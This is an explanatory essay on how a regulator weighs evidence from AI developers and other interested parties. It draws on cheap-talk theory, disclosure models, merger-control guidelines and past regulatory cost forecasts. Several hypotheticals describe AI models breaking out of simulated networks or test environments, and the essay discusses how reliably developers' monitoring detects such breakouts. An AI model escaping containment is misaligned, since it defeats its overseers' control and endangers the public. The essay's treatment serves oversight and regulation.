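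A developer that objects to any test might still answer a comparative question truthfully. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who earns the same from selling either. The buyer would ignore a claim that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. In the example, naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves the buyer better off too. A regulator could similarly ask the developer which of two equally expensive tests catches more intrusions. This works only if the developer doesn't care which test it has to run. Wolitzky warns that even a slight preference between the options may determine the answer instead of the facts.

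*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) describes a persistent finding that people reveal more in experiments than the theory predicts. AI models reveal even more. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's role, all of them revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5. The models mostly reported the true number plus the bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number. The cut-offs are therefore a pessimistic guide to what an official can learn from cheap talk. But a company with lawyers and a large sum at stake may act more strategically than an experimental subject, so the official should not count on similar candour.

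*Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender who dislikes leaving the audience with a false belief. If lying itself carries no separate penalty, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The paper proves that if the sender also loses even a little by lying, the equilibrium it studies becomes fully informative, so the audience learns everything the sender knows. This is a result about one model, but it supports asking a named executive to sign a cost figure under penalty for false statements.

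### When silence is bad news

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap-talk models with models in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie. Models of the second kind began with Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. They fit test logs and invoices better than letters, if the official can verify the logs and invoices.

Suppose every developer has run the network test and holds a verifiable score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely and higher ones safer. If nobody publishes, the official assumes an average score of 50 for each. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, so the official can infer that any developer who stays silent scored 0.

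Milgrom modelled a salesman who may withhold facts but may not misreport them, and a buyer who can tell when he is withholding something. He proved that in equilibrium the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as possible, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom noted that Grossman had given essentially the same argument, and he named a regulated firm and a regulator as another pair to which such models apply.

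The result depends on the listener knowing that the sender has something to disclose. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, explains that this scepticism is inappropriate when a seller may have no information and cannot prove that it has none. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, likewise find that full truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium when the listener is unsure what the sender knows.

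Suppose 50 of 100 models are dangerous, and developers have tested half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones. They publish every clean result and hide every alarming one, so they publish 25 results and say nothing about the other 75 models. Of those 75, 50 are dangerous, so a developer's silence about a model raises the probability that it is dangerous from 1/2 to 2/3. Developers are hiding an alarming result for only 25 of the 75, because they never tested the other 50. If they had tested all 100, silence would prove that a model was dangerous. The official therefore learns more from silence after finding out which models a developer has tested.

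Silence is also weaker evidence of bad news when disclosure is expensive or when good performers have reasons to keep quiet. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a finding that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not post them, while restaurants with somewhat lower ratings posted theirs to distinguish themselves from those rated lower still. Where the law requires firms to report bad news, silence can be mildly reassuring, provided the official believes that firms obey the law.

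A firm can also mislead without hiding that it has more data. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the available facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer should then assume that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported.

This applies to Developer A's claim that the test found nothing alarming in ten models. Suppose each of a careful developer's models independently has a 90 percent chance of passing the test, and each of a careless developer's has a 50 percent chance. If A tested only ten models and all ten passed, the likelihood ratio in favour of A being careful is (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. If A tested forty and reported ten that passed, the ratio is almost exactly 1, because even a careless developer would nearly always have ten passes to report. Regulators can judge the claim better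 by asking how many models A tested, and checking the answer, than by applying any general discount for dishonesty.

### Relying on parties with opposite stakes

An official could try to avoid all this by letting interested parties correct one another, as opposing lawyers do in court. If A's invoices leave out a cheap tool that would do the same job, B has good reason to mention it because it wants the estimate low. A likewise has reason to point out any staff time that B leaves out.

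Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether competition of this kind brings out all the relevant verifiable facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker understands the subject and the parties' interests, and reasons strategically about what the parties leave out. Competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker without those advantages, but it can make up for much of what the decision-maker lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because some party will then want to reveal any fact that another would like to hide. Their 1985 working paper adds that in some other settings a decision-maker needs both competition and scepticism.

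A and B have opposing interests on cost, but they may have the same interest on risk. If both companies' models broke out of the simulated network, neither company may want the official to know, and campaigners who would gladly publish the results don't have them. Hearing from several parties doesn't protect the official in this case. For each claim, the official should therefore check whether someone who knows the facts would gain by contradicting it. The evidence list can show this if the official also notes who could know the facts.

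Adding more sources can even leave a regulator worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing evidence is burdensome, each party may disclose less because others might disclose it, so the listener can be worse off with more parties. When concealing or falsifying evidence is the burdensome act, one party's openness encourages the others under some conditions. This suggests making disclosure less burdensome, with a standard form and protection for trade secrets, before inviting more comments.

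Opposed parties can also help when none of them can verify anything, but the methods are harsher. Wolitzky describes a receiver who asks two senders the same question and, if their answers differ, takes an action that both dislike. Honest answers are then an equilibrium, because a sender who lies while the other tells the truth triggers the penalty. Wolitzky notes that such an action may not realistically exist. An agency could also hardly justify a bad rule on the grounds that two companies disagreed about its cost.

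The official also should not split the difference between A's $5 million and B's $1 million, because a party that expects this has a reason to exaggerate further. The official would do better to ask both developers for a breakdown by staff, computing and outside contractors, and to find out which items account for the $4 million gap.

### Discounting data

An official can use a likelihood ratio to weigh a statement like "the test is too costly". When a firm supplies measurements, the official also has to decide how much to correct them and how uncertain to be about the correction. Statisticians who combine results from many studies, a practice called evidence synthesis, have methods for both.

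One way to discount a study's result is bias adjustment. The analyst estimates how far the result is likely to be off because of how the study was carried out, subtracts that amount, and adds the uncertainty about the bias to the uncertainty already in the data. If the result y has standard error s, and the expected bias m has standard deviation d, the adjusted result is y − m, with standard error √(s² + d²).

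Suppose the average cost in A's records is $5 million per model, with a standard error of $0.5 million. The official finds that A counted engineers it would have employed anyway, and judges that the figure is about $1.5 million too high, give or take $1 million. The adjusted figure is $3.5 million, with a standard error of about $1.1 million. Suppose B's average is $1 million, with a standard error of $0.3 million, and the official judges that B left out about $1 million of staff time, give or take $0.8 million. B's adjusted figure is $2 million, with a standard error of about $0.85 million.

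Pooling the two adjusted figures, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about $2.6 million with a standard error of $0.7 million. Pooling the raw figures the same way would give $2.1 million with a standard error of under $0.3 million, a lower estimate that looks more precise than it is. If A sent records for a thousand more models, the $0.5 million of ordinary error would almost vanish, but the $1 million of uncertainty about A's accounting would remain.

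The other method keeps the firm's result but counts it as if it came from a smaller study. Statisticians call one common form a power prior, because it raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1. Suppose A reports that its model broke into the simulated network in 2 of 40 attempts, and a public laboratory records 3 break-ins in 10. At full weight, the combined rate is 5 in 50, or 10 percent. If the official gives A's data a weight of one quarter, they count as half a break-in in 10 attempts, and the combined rate is 3.5 in 20, or 17.5 percent. If the official ignores A's data, the rate is 30 percent, based on only 10 attempts.

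When the direction of a bias is clear, as with A's engineers, the official should adjust the result to correct for it. Down-weighting would only reduce the bias's effect. If A used an easy-to-defend network, its 5 percent rate is too low, and counting it at quarter weight still pulls the final estimate down. Down-weighting is better when the data might not apply, perhaps because A tested an older model. In both cases, colleagues should set the adjustments separately, before anyone calculates how the adjustments change the final estimate. Otherwise they could too easily choose the discount that produces the answer they prefer.

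### Objections

All of these calculations use guessed probabilities. Nobody has measured how often Developer A complains about bearable costs, and writing 0.80 may make a guess look more reliable than it is. But an official who reads the letter and feels "somewhat persuaded" has made the same guess without showing it to anyone. The official also seldom needs an exact figure. Suppose the official would drop the requirement only if it were more likely than not to be too costly. If the official initially puts that probability at 0.30, A's complaint is enough only if A would complain about a bearable cost less than about 41 percent of the time. Colleagues who can't choose between 0.70 and 0.90 for that rate can still agree that it is well above 41 percent.

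The objection has more force against admissions, because their weight depends on a small probability that is hard to estimate. If A would falsely call an excessive cost bearable 5 percent of the time, its admission lowers the official's belief that the cost is excessive to 0.10. At 1 percent the belief falls to 0.02, and at 10 percent it falls only to 0.18. The official should report that range and not just the 0.10. A firm's past record can narrow some of these guesses.

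Stakes are also hard to measure. In the cheap-talk model, any bias between about $0.8 million and $2.5 million leaves only two possible messages, "low" and "high", so the official can be fairly sure that an exact figure is unreliable without knowing the stake exactly. But the cut-off between the two falls from $3.3 million to zero as the bias rises across that range, so what "high" means remains uncertain.

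Regulators may learn more from how a firm reacts to the prospect of better evidence than from an estimate of its stake. Kartik and colleagues prove, roughly, that when two people start from different beliefs, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view on average. If A sincerely thinks the test is too costly, it should expect an independent costing to help persuade the official. If A refuses the costing, that is some evidence that it doubts its own claim, though it may also be protecting trade secrets or avoiding the expense.

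A third complaint, that discounting by source attacks the speaker instead of the argument, would be fair if the official rejected reasoning because a company had supplied it. If A argues that the test is unrealistic because the simulated network has no defenders, the official can check the network, and once the fact is confirmed, A's stake has no bearing on it. The stake matters for claims the official has to take on trust, and for what A chose not to mention. The same applies to a campaigner's account of a private conversation or an insurer's summary of its claims data.

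Regulators also should not give a source's stake in the outcome more weight than its knowledge. Hummel and colleagues identify conditions under which a listener choosing between two sources should prefer the one with more expertise to the one whose preferences are closer to the listener's own. An engineer at Developer A who has run the network test may deserve more attention than a disinterested academic who has never seen it.

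The hardest objection to answer is that heavy discounting gives firms less reason to be candid. If the official ignores everything developers say, they have no reason to provide useful information, and the official's low opinion of their letters becomes correct. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium like this, called "babbling". Milgrom's sales model has one too, but he thinks it unreasonable there because a buyer would not really ignore precise, verifiable facts. An official who discounts letters heavily can still give verified invoices nearly full weight, and should announce this before asking for evidence.

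Even a correctly calculated discount gives A a weak incentive to be honest about the cost, because complaining helps it slightly and admitting that the cost is bearable hurts it a lot. If A notices this and stops making admissions, the official loses A's most informative statements. No choice of likelihood ratio can prevent that, because the problem is how the official uses the admission. The official can reduce the problem by applying the requirement to every covered developer, so that one that admitted the cost was bearable doesn't face a heavier burden than rivals that complained. The official can also ask about costs before announcing which test the rule might require, while A is still unsure which answer would help it.

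## Grading evidence by how it came to exist: rules from merger control

Even after the network test has become public, the official can look for records that developers made before anyone proposed the test, when they did not know which figure would later help the company. Competition authorities have long relied on such records because they face much the same problem. When two companies want to merge, the authority has to predict whether the merger would weaken competition, and the companies, which want approval, hold most of the evidence.

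In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) makes this prediction. Its *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (3 September 2026 edition) describe how it weighs evidence. Those rules predate the 2026 revision, which concerned the benefits that companies claim for a merger.

### UK rules on documents and conduct

The CMA has no fixed ranking of evidence, so an email may count for more or less than a statistical study, depending on the quality of each. It interprets each document in light of the circumstances that produced it. The CMA is likely to give more weight to an internal document that supports a merging company's claims if the company wrote it before contemplating the merger, or if it agrees with other evidence. It treats documents from rivals and customers with an interest in the outcome the same way. The CMA also considers a document's purpose, such as whether it helped a board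 make a decision.

The date matters because it affects how likely a company is to write down a false figure. A company that budgets $5 million for a $1 million test misallocates its own money, so it is much less likely to put that figure in its budget than in a letter to a regulator. But ordinary-course documents, the records a firm makes to run its business, avoid only the motive of persuading a regulator. They can still mislead, because a manager may inflate a budget request to get a bigger team, or a product team may play down a fault to get its launch approved.

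If companies complete a merger while the CMA can still investigate it, the CMA may give no weight to the merged company's unchanged behaviour, because the company has a reason to wait until the CMA can no longer act. A developer that tests every model thoroughly while Congress debates a testing bill could likewise stop if the bill fails. The official therefore has to ask which claim the developer's testing supports. It would be weak evidence that developers will test without a law, but strong evidence that testing every model is feasible, and it would produce real cost records.

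Regulators should also be careful about what they infer from missing documents. The CMA may learn little from a lack of documents showing that two companies compete if those companies seldom write such things down or regularly delete them. A company that decides to enter a market by buying a rival may also drop its own plans to enter, so the absence of plans doesn't show that it would have stayed out without the purchase. In that case, the CMA looks at whether the company had the incentive and ability to enter. Similarly, an AI developer that expects a legal testing requirement might shelve its own testing programme, so an official should not conclude from missing plans that the developer would never have tested voluntarily.

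An official needs to know how reliably a developer's monitoring detects incidents before treating an empty incident log as evidence of safety. Suppose AI agents broke out of a developer's test environment five times last year. If the monitoring had a 10 percent chance of catching each breakout, independently of the others, the log would be empty 59 percent of the time. If the chance were 80 percent, the log would be empty only about three times in 10,000.

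In industries that change so fast that the past is a poor guide to the future, the CMA may place particular weight on internal documents, on similarities between the products that companies are developing, and on market participants' views and expansion plans. A lack of historical data does not by itself stop the CMA from finding that a merger would harm competition. This approach fits frontier AI well, because test results for last year's model may be of little use in predicting what next year's will do. A developer's internal forecast of its next model's abilities could be the best evidence anyone has, though the developer may be wrong.

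### Testing the benefits that companies claim

Merging companies often argue that a merger will benefit their customers by cutting costs or speeding up research. Competition authorities call such gains efficiencies. The CMA takes them into account only when verifiable evidence supports them, according to *Merger efficiencies*, the section it revised in 2026. To prevent a finding of harm, an efficiency must strengthen rivalry in the market where the harm would arise, and it must be likely, arrive in time and be large enough to offset the harm. It must also benefit UK customers and depend on the merger, meaning that the companies could not realistically achieve it another way.

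The CMA looks first to ordinary-course material, such as operating data, board papers and the companies' own valuation of the deal. It also considers whether the companies delivered similar benefits after earlier mergers. They may add analysis prepared for the review, and the CMA then asks how far other evidence supports it. An economic model, for example, should rest on assumptions that have evidence behind them. Late material may carry less weight because the CMA has less time to check it. The CMA has some reason for this caution. In studies it cites of mergers between competitors, the promised efficiencies often failed to appear or benefited customers too little to make up for the lost competition.

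Officials can use the same questions to test a developer's claims about the benefits of having no rule. Suppose Developer A tells the official that, without the network test, it could release a model three weeks earlier, and that hospitals would use the model to find and repair flaws in their software. The official can check whether A's release calendar from before the proposal already allowed three weeks for such a test. Records of A's previous model may show whether hospitals used it to repair anything. The official should also ask whether the benefit depends on dropping the test. If A could safely give a few hospital security teams early access while the test runs, hospitals would still get most of the benefit with the requirement in place.

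Merger law's requirement that benefits reach substantially the same customers who are harmed transfers less well to AI regulation. In September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the European Commission's decision to stop Booking, which dominates online hotel booking in Europe, from buying the flight agency eTraveli. According to Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli*, benefits to flight customers could not offset the harm to hotel customers, because the two groups were not substantially the same people. An AI regulator usually has to consider the public as a whole, so it could not ignore a gain to hospitals merely because the risk falls on banks. It should still record who gains and who bears the risk, since a single total would hide that.

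### The US rules, and whether they still apply

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued joint merger guidelines in 2023. Under Section 4.1, *Sources of Evidence*, the agencies typically give a company's ordinary business records greater weight than contradictory statements from an employee with an interest in the outcome.

The agencies also give less weight to predictions that merging companies or their employees offer to allay concerns, even when the prediction appears in an ordinary-course document, however early its date. This is a useful correction to the CMA's readiness to rely on internal documents where history is short. An official should take it seriously if a developer's planning memo forecasts that the next model will be able to break into company networks, but should be more cautious about a memo of the same date forecasting that it won't, because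 the team that wrote it probably wanted to launch.

Similarly, a plan to raise prices or cut research after the merger can be highly informative, but the agencies give little weight to the absence of such a plan or to a stated intention to behave well. They also recognise that a customer may hesitate to contradict a supplier it depends on. An AI regulator could allow for the same hesitation among businesses that build on a developer's model and evaluators who need the developer's permission to test it.

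A company's spending can reveal expectations it hasn't written down. If a buyer pays more for a company than it is worth on its own, the agencies may suspect that the buyer expects to profit from weaker competition. Similarly, if an AI developer publicly calls break-ins implausible but spends heavily to contain them, a regulator may suspect that the developer thinks they are more likely than it says, although it may only be guarding against an unlikely disaster.

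Section 3.3 covers efficiencies and sets stricter rules than the CMA does for how companies prove them. The US agencies credit a claimed benefit only if they can verify it with a reliable method and evidence that does not depend on the merging companies' subjective predictions. The CMA will consider a company's business plan as evidence of a future benefit if the plan stands up to checking.

The Biden administration issued these guidelines, but the FTC announced in February 2025, after the change of government, that they were still in effect. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that constantly replacing guidelines would damage the agencies' credibility. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports that an FTC lawyer found them helpful for AI mergers because the field is so volatile. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* for the third quarter of 2026 still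 treats them as current. Courts need not follow them, however, because they are only guidance. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) explains that judges found earlier editions persuasive partly because they reflected a consensus among competition specialists, whereas appointees of one party wrote the 2023 edition.

### A grading table for AI evidence

The table below applies the British and American rules to six kinds of AI evidence. A launch-review memo is an internal paper on whether to release a model, and a system card is a developer's published document on a model's abilities, tests and risks. The grades are judgements about how much weight to give each kind of evidence at first, and no competition authority has issued them.

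| Evidence | Why the developer makes it | Weight if it reassures | Weight if it is unwelcome to the developer | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-review memo | To decide on a release | Medium for test results, low for predictions | High | The author gains from a launch, or lawyers rewrote the text |
| Safety budget | To allocate money and staff | High for money spent, low for money promised | High | The firm relabelled ordinary engineering as safety work |
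| Incident log | To find and fix faults | Low until the detection rate is known | High that the incident happened, low on how common such incidents are | Staff delete entries, or monitoring has improved |
| System card | To inform customers and the public | Medium for results with a full method, low for summaries | High, unless the news was about to come out anyway | The firm reports only some of its tests |
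| Consultation response | To influence a rule | Low | High for a real concession | The firm attaches records that the official can verify |
| Executive testimony | To influence lawmakers or regulators | Low, and lower if business records contradict it | Medium, since a warning can also advertise a powerful model | A false statement carries a penalty |

An official should grade each claim in a document separately. One launch-review memo might contain the number of hours engineers spent on a test, an admission that the model escaped its simulated network, and a prediction that customers will never see this happen. The official can rely heavily on the hours and the admission while discounting the prediction.

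Before applying the American preference for records, the official should also check that the two sources are about the same thing. Suppose an executive testifies that the network test takes six weeks, but the developer's calendar for March shows nine days. The executive may be exaggerating, or the calendar may cover only the days when the test was running, not the weeks that engineers spent building the network and studying the results.

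Evidence with a low grade is still worth keeping. The CMA applies its standard of proof to its overall conclusion, not to each step of the analysis, so several modest pieces of evidence can together support a finding that none could support alone, provided they are independent.

### One merger and many developers

A merger authority judges a single transaction, and the companies' intentions are often central, so one memo about raising prices can matter a great deal. One document is seldom as useful to a rule-writer. A memo showing that Developer A released a model after it failed the network test is strong evidence about A, but it does not show how often other developers do the same, or whether a failed test predicts real attacks. To write a rule for the whole industry, the rule-writer needs the same kind of record from several developers, including some of the smaller ones.

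Internal documents are also better evidence of what a company knew, planned and spent than of facts it never discovered. Merger authorities can often work with evidence of knowledge and plans, because they are largely trying to predict how the merged company will behave. AI regulators need to know whether a safeguard works, and even a developer's most candid internal memo may be wrong about that.

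Merger authorities also have powers that an agency drafting AI rules may lack. In the United States, they can demand extensive internal material through a "second request". Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Department of Justice returned to a faster procedure for some requests. Companies first produce a smaller set of priority documents, and the department may then close the case, narrow the request or insist on full compliance. These powers have limits. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* reports that in February 2026 a federal court struck down a form that made companies supply more information at the outset.

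Companies can also be penalized for false answers. On 19 October 2026 the European Commission sent formal charges to a private equity firm over allegedly incorrect or misleading information in the Commission's review of a €19 billion purchase. According to the National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026), such cases can end in heavy fines or the loss of the merger's approval.

Without comparable powers, an official sees only the ordinary-course documents that the developer chooses to send. Suppose A has written 40 launch-review memos, ten of which record a serious worry, and sends three of the other 30. All three are authentic and predate the proposal, but they prove almost nothing because A selected them.

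If the official chose three of the 40 memos at random, there would still be a 41 percent chance that none of them was worrying. With ten random choices, that chance falls to about 4 percent. Who selects the documents can therefore matter as much as who wrote them and when. A memo attached to a consultation response should keep the response's low grade until the official has seen the rest of the series.

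### Documents written to be found

Companies know that competition authorities favour early internal documents, and their lawyers advise them accordingly. On 30 April 2026, the European Commission published draft merger guidelines that include, for the first time, a chapter on evidence. *Draft of the New EU Merger Guidelines* (2026), by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, concludes from that chapter that careful documentation in advance is important. Noerr's *Draft EU Merger Guidelines* recommends "document discipline from the earliest stage of deal planning". A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined* lists internal investment plans and research roadmaps among the documents that tend to "land well".

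None of this advice is improper. A company with good reasons for a merger is wise to write them down while it is considering them. But a document that a company writes for a future regulator to find resembles an ordinary business record only in its date. That early date proves less the more easily the company can predict what the regulator will want to see.

AI developers have had especially long notice that regulation might come. Companies usually begin to consider a merger on a particular day, and the CMA can separate documents written before that day from those written after it. AI safety rules have no equivalent date. The American AI Security Act dates from November 2026, but people had already been arguing for years about testing models before release, so a developer's staff could have written any recent launch-review memo with a regulator in mind. A document's date is more useful when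 the document records a narrow fact. For example, an invoice for computing time from early 2025 is unlikely to reflect a plan to influence a network test that nobody had yet proposed.

The official can also favour records that the company has to act on. Engineers use calendars, purchase orders and fault reports to coordinate their work, so false entries would cause confusion, whereas a false statement about the company's commitment to safety would not. If staff call a danger negligible in a memo, the official can check what the company did next, such as whether it delayed the release or moved engineers to work on the problem.

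If lawyers have taught staff to avoid damaging sentences, a clean file is weaker evidence than it used to be, but an admission that still appears is as strong as before and may even be stronger.

A regulator that searches launch-review memos for embarrassing sentences could also weaken one of the safeguards it wants to encourage. Engineers may stop recording their doubts about a model, and the person who decides on its release may then never hear of them. Merger authorities hardly have to consider this risk, because a company's products become no more dangerous when an executive stops writing candid emails about a competitor. AI regulators therefore have good reason to ask first for test logs and spending records, and to request memos only for questions that those records cannot answer.

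### More room for claimed benefits in Europe

The EU's draft gives companies more opportunity to argue that a merger is beneficial. It invites them to present a "theory of benefit" before anyone has identified a competition problem. Gleiss Lutz notes that doing so no longer amounts to admitting harm. In capital-intensive sectors such as defence and energy, the Commission could accept benefits that take longer to appear. The text was still a draft on 26 November 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

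The draft still keeps most of the older safeguards on companies' evidence. Benefits must be verifiable, specific to the merger and good for consumers. The companies have to prove these benefits, and the Commission has to prove harm, both to the standard of "more likely than not". Documents that companies prepare after announcing a deal have "generally limited value" in clearing it. Courts are receptive to this approach. In the Booking case, an economic analysis produced during the Commission's review carried less weight than documents written in the ordinary course of business.

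ERT (2026), a group representing large European companies, wants the Commission to go further and apply the same evidentiary standard and categories of evidence to harm and benefit. It objects that companies must quantify benefits while the Commission need not quantify harm. It also asks the Commission not to dismiss a company's economic model merely by disputing its assumptions. The consumer organisation BEUC thinks policy has erred in the opposite direction. *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* (Barbini and Renié, 2026), published on its blog, argues that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups. Both organisations have a stake in the final text, and the average effect of past mergers does not show whether a particular claim of benefit is true.

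ERT's demand for equal standards is reasonable, and the CMA already commits to a consistent approach to evidence of harm and of benefit. An official who required invoices for every claim about the network test's cost, but accepted its safety benefit on trust, would be biased towards the rule. Equal standards require the official to ask how each side's evidence came to exist, but they allow a purchase order to carry more weight than a lobbyist's estimate. For instance, the university team that designed the test says it predicts real attacks. If the team recorded its method and predictions before it ran the study, that record should count for more than an analysis it produced after the agency asked for comments.

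## How accurate regulated firms' evidence has been

When weighing Developer A's letter, the official guessed that A would complain about a bearable cost 80 percent of the time. Regulators can improve on guesses like this by looking at the record of other regulated industries. The longest record is on the cost of pollution and workplace safety rules, because researchers later checked what companies had paid to comply with some of those rules.

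### Forecasts compared with later spending

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecasts of total cost with later estimates for 28 rules, most of them American. They counted a forecast as roughly right if the later estimate was within 25 percent of it. The forecasts were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. For the other 11, the forecast was roughly right or the evidence was inconclusive.

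Those forecasts came from government agencies, so the result provides little direct evidence about how far to trust a company. In an earlier version covering 25 rules, circulated in 1999, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson explain that they left out industry's own estimates because companies might strategically overstate costs.

Most figures for industry come from other studies, which *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarizes. A consultancy found in 1980 that industry had overestimated the capital cost of four of five pollution rules, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had overestimated three. In 1997, Hart Hodges examined cost forecasts for 12 rules, mostly from industry. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure.

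| Review | Whose forecasts | Rules | Too high | Too low | Accurate or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges, 1997 | Mainly industry | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Government agencies | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| OMB, 2005 | US federal agencies | 47 | 16 | 12 | 19 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | UK government | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Hodges' result is the most damaging to industry, but it is less certain than the others. Harrington and colleagues object that Hodges sometimes compared an early forecast with a later one instead of with actual spending.

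One of the best-known cases is vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make PVC plastic. In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed limiting workers' exposure to one part per million. The president of Firestone's plastics division warned of "a collision course with economic disaster", according to The American Prospect. Researchers at the Wharton School later put the cost of compliance at about $20 million a year, and PVC prices rose by about 6 percent. A new process for stripping the gas out of the plastic reached the market within a year of the rule.

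Forecast errors are more evenly split in the third row of the table, which comes from OMB's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*. OMB is the White House budget office, which reviews agencies' major rules. It found 16 cost forecasts too high and 12 too low, and noted that a single study of household appliances accounted for the whole difference.

The reviewers also disagreed about what counts as an overestimate. In 1976 OSHA required engineering controls on the ovens that turn coal into coke. The industry spent far less than OSHA had forecast, largely because many plants did not comply. Harrington and colleagues recorded the total cost as overestimated because spending was low. OMB concluded that the controls had proved infeasible and recorded the same cost as underestimated. Anyone who cites low spending as proof that a company exaggerated should first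 check whether the company did what the rule required.

The reviews are also not independent of one another. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, call the older conclusions "largely suggestive", partly because the reviews reuse the same small set of rules. One unpublished study supplied 13 of the 18 EPA rules in OMB's sample. Actual costs are also estimates, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. By 2022 the EPA believed it had overestimated the cost of its limits on mercury from power plants by billions of dollars. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) explains that the agency could not be sure because many coal plants closed after the rule took effect, but natural gas had become much cheaper at the same time.

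### Wrong most of the time, or wrong on average?

Suppose nine out of ten rules cost $80 million each, the tenth costs $280 million, and nobody can tell beforehand which one will be the expensive one. The average cost is $100 million, so $100 million is an unbiased forecast for each rule, even though it will be too high nine times out of ten.

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, thinks regulatory costs may well follow a lopsided pattern like this. Total cost is usually the cost per plant multiplied by the number of plants, and when both are uncertain, their product has a small chance of being very large.

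Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can make unbiased forecasts look exaggerated. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the unbiased forecast is 100. The ratio will be either 2 or 2/3, which averages 1.33 and looks like a 33 percent exaggeration. Simpson used a better test on the 18 rules with usable figures, checking whether later costs rose one for one with the forecasts, and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. With only 18 rules, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. Individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times as much.

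This gives the Commerce official a reason to widen the range around a cost forecast before moving its centre. The argument is a weaker defence of industry's forecasts than of the agencies'. A lopsided distribution can explain why 14 of the agencies' forecasts were too high and three too low, but it would have to be extremely lopsided to explain why 11 of industry's 12 were more than double the actual cost.

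### Why forecasts run high

Companies find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. When analysts first estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, nobody could yet commercially produce the compound that would replace them in car air conditioners. By the early 1990s, most new American cars used it. Scrubbers at power stations that had to cut sulphur dioxide removed about 95 percent of the gas, while forecasters had assumed 80 to 85 percent. For nearly 70 percent of the 13 rules that Fraas and colleagues examined, firms complied in substantially different ways from those the EPA had expected.

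Delay can be one reason an industry's cost forecast turns out too high. If the industry's protests postpone a rule by two years, engineers have two more years to find a cheaper method, and the original forecast may have been about right for a rule that took effect at once.

Many forecasts are also wrong about how much pollution a rule will remove. Harrington and colleagues found that the EPA and OSHA overestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they underestimated it. They more often overestimated the amount removed, because emissions were already falling or because firms did not comply. In those cases, both the total cost and the benefits are lower than forecast. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023), which covers the same 13 EPA rules, found that the two most common causes of error were wrong assumptions about conditions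 without the rule and too little allowance for new technology.

Agencies often soften a rule between proposing it and adopting it. One study that Harrington and colleagues cite found cost-saving changes in all 12 rules it examined. Some of these changes come days before publication, and the agency's economists may not update their cost estimate, though Harrington and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence of how often that happens. If A estimates the cost of the network test as first proposed and the final rule exempts minor model updates, A's figure will be too high even if A was scrupulous.

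Errors in agencies' cost estimates also get uneven scrutiny, because companies complain loudly when an estimate is far too low but hardly anyone has a reason to complain when it is far too high. OSHA overlooked an important substitute when it forecast the cost of its formaldehyde rule, and Harrington and colleagues think someone would probably have caught the mistake if it had made the estimate too low.

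Firms may also overstate costs strategically. *The Tolerable Cost of European Union Regulation* (Fooks and Mills, 2017) examined 11 British government assessments of employment rules that came from the EU. Businesses' estimates were typically higher than officials' own. Officials sometimes rejected them or adjusted them downwards, but more often accepted them at face value. For a rule on drivers' working hours, just under half of employers said they would need more vehicles. Officials thought this might be "a little pessimistic" and had no other evidence, yet they included an illustrative cost of £37.8 million for leasing 12,600 vehicles for six months at £500 a month.

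A company may give a high cost estimate in good faith. An engineer estimating the cost of a rule that may never take effect will probably assume the company would buy equipment already on the market, because designing something cheaper takes time. A cautious company may also estimate high to avoid budgeting too little. Regulators can partly distinguish between these explanations by asking how the company reached its estimate and which cheaper methods it considered.

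### When the error goes the other way

Several of OMB's 47 rules cost more than forecast. The third brake light that American cars have carried since the 1980s cost twice as much as the government predicted and prevented about an eighth of the predicted harm, though OMB still considered it very good value. Repairs under a vehicle inspection programme cost slightly more than the EPA expected and reduced emissions by much less than it expected.

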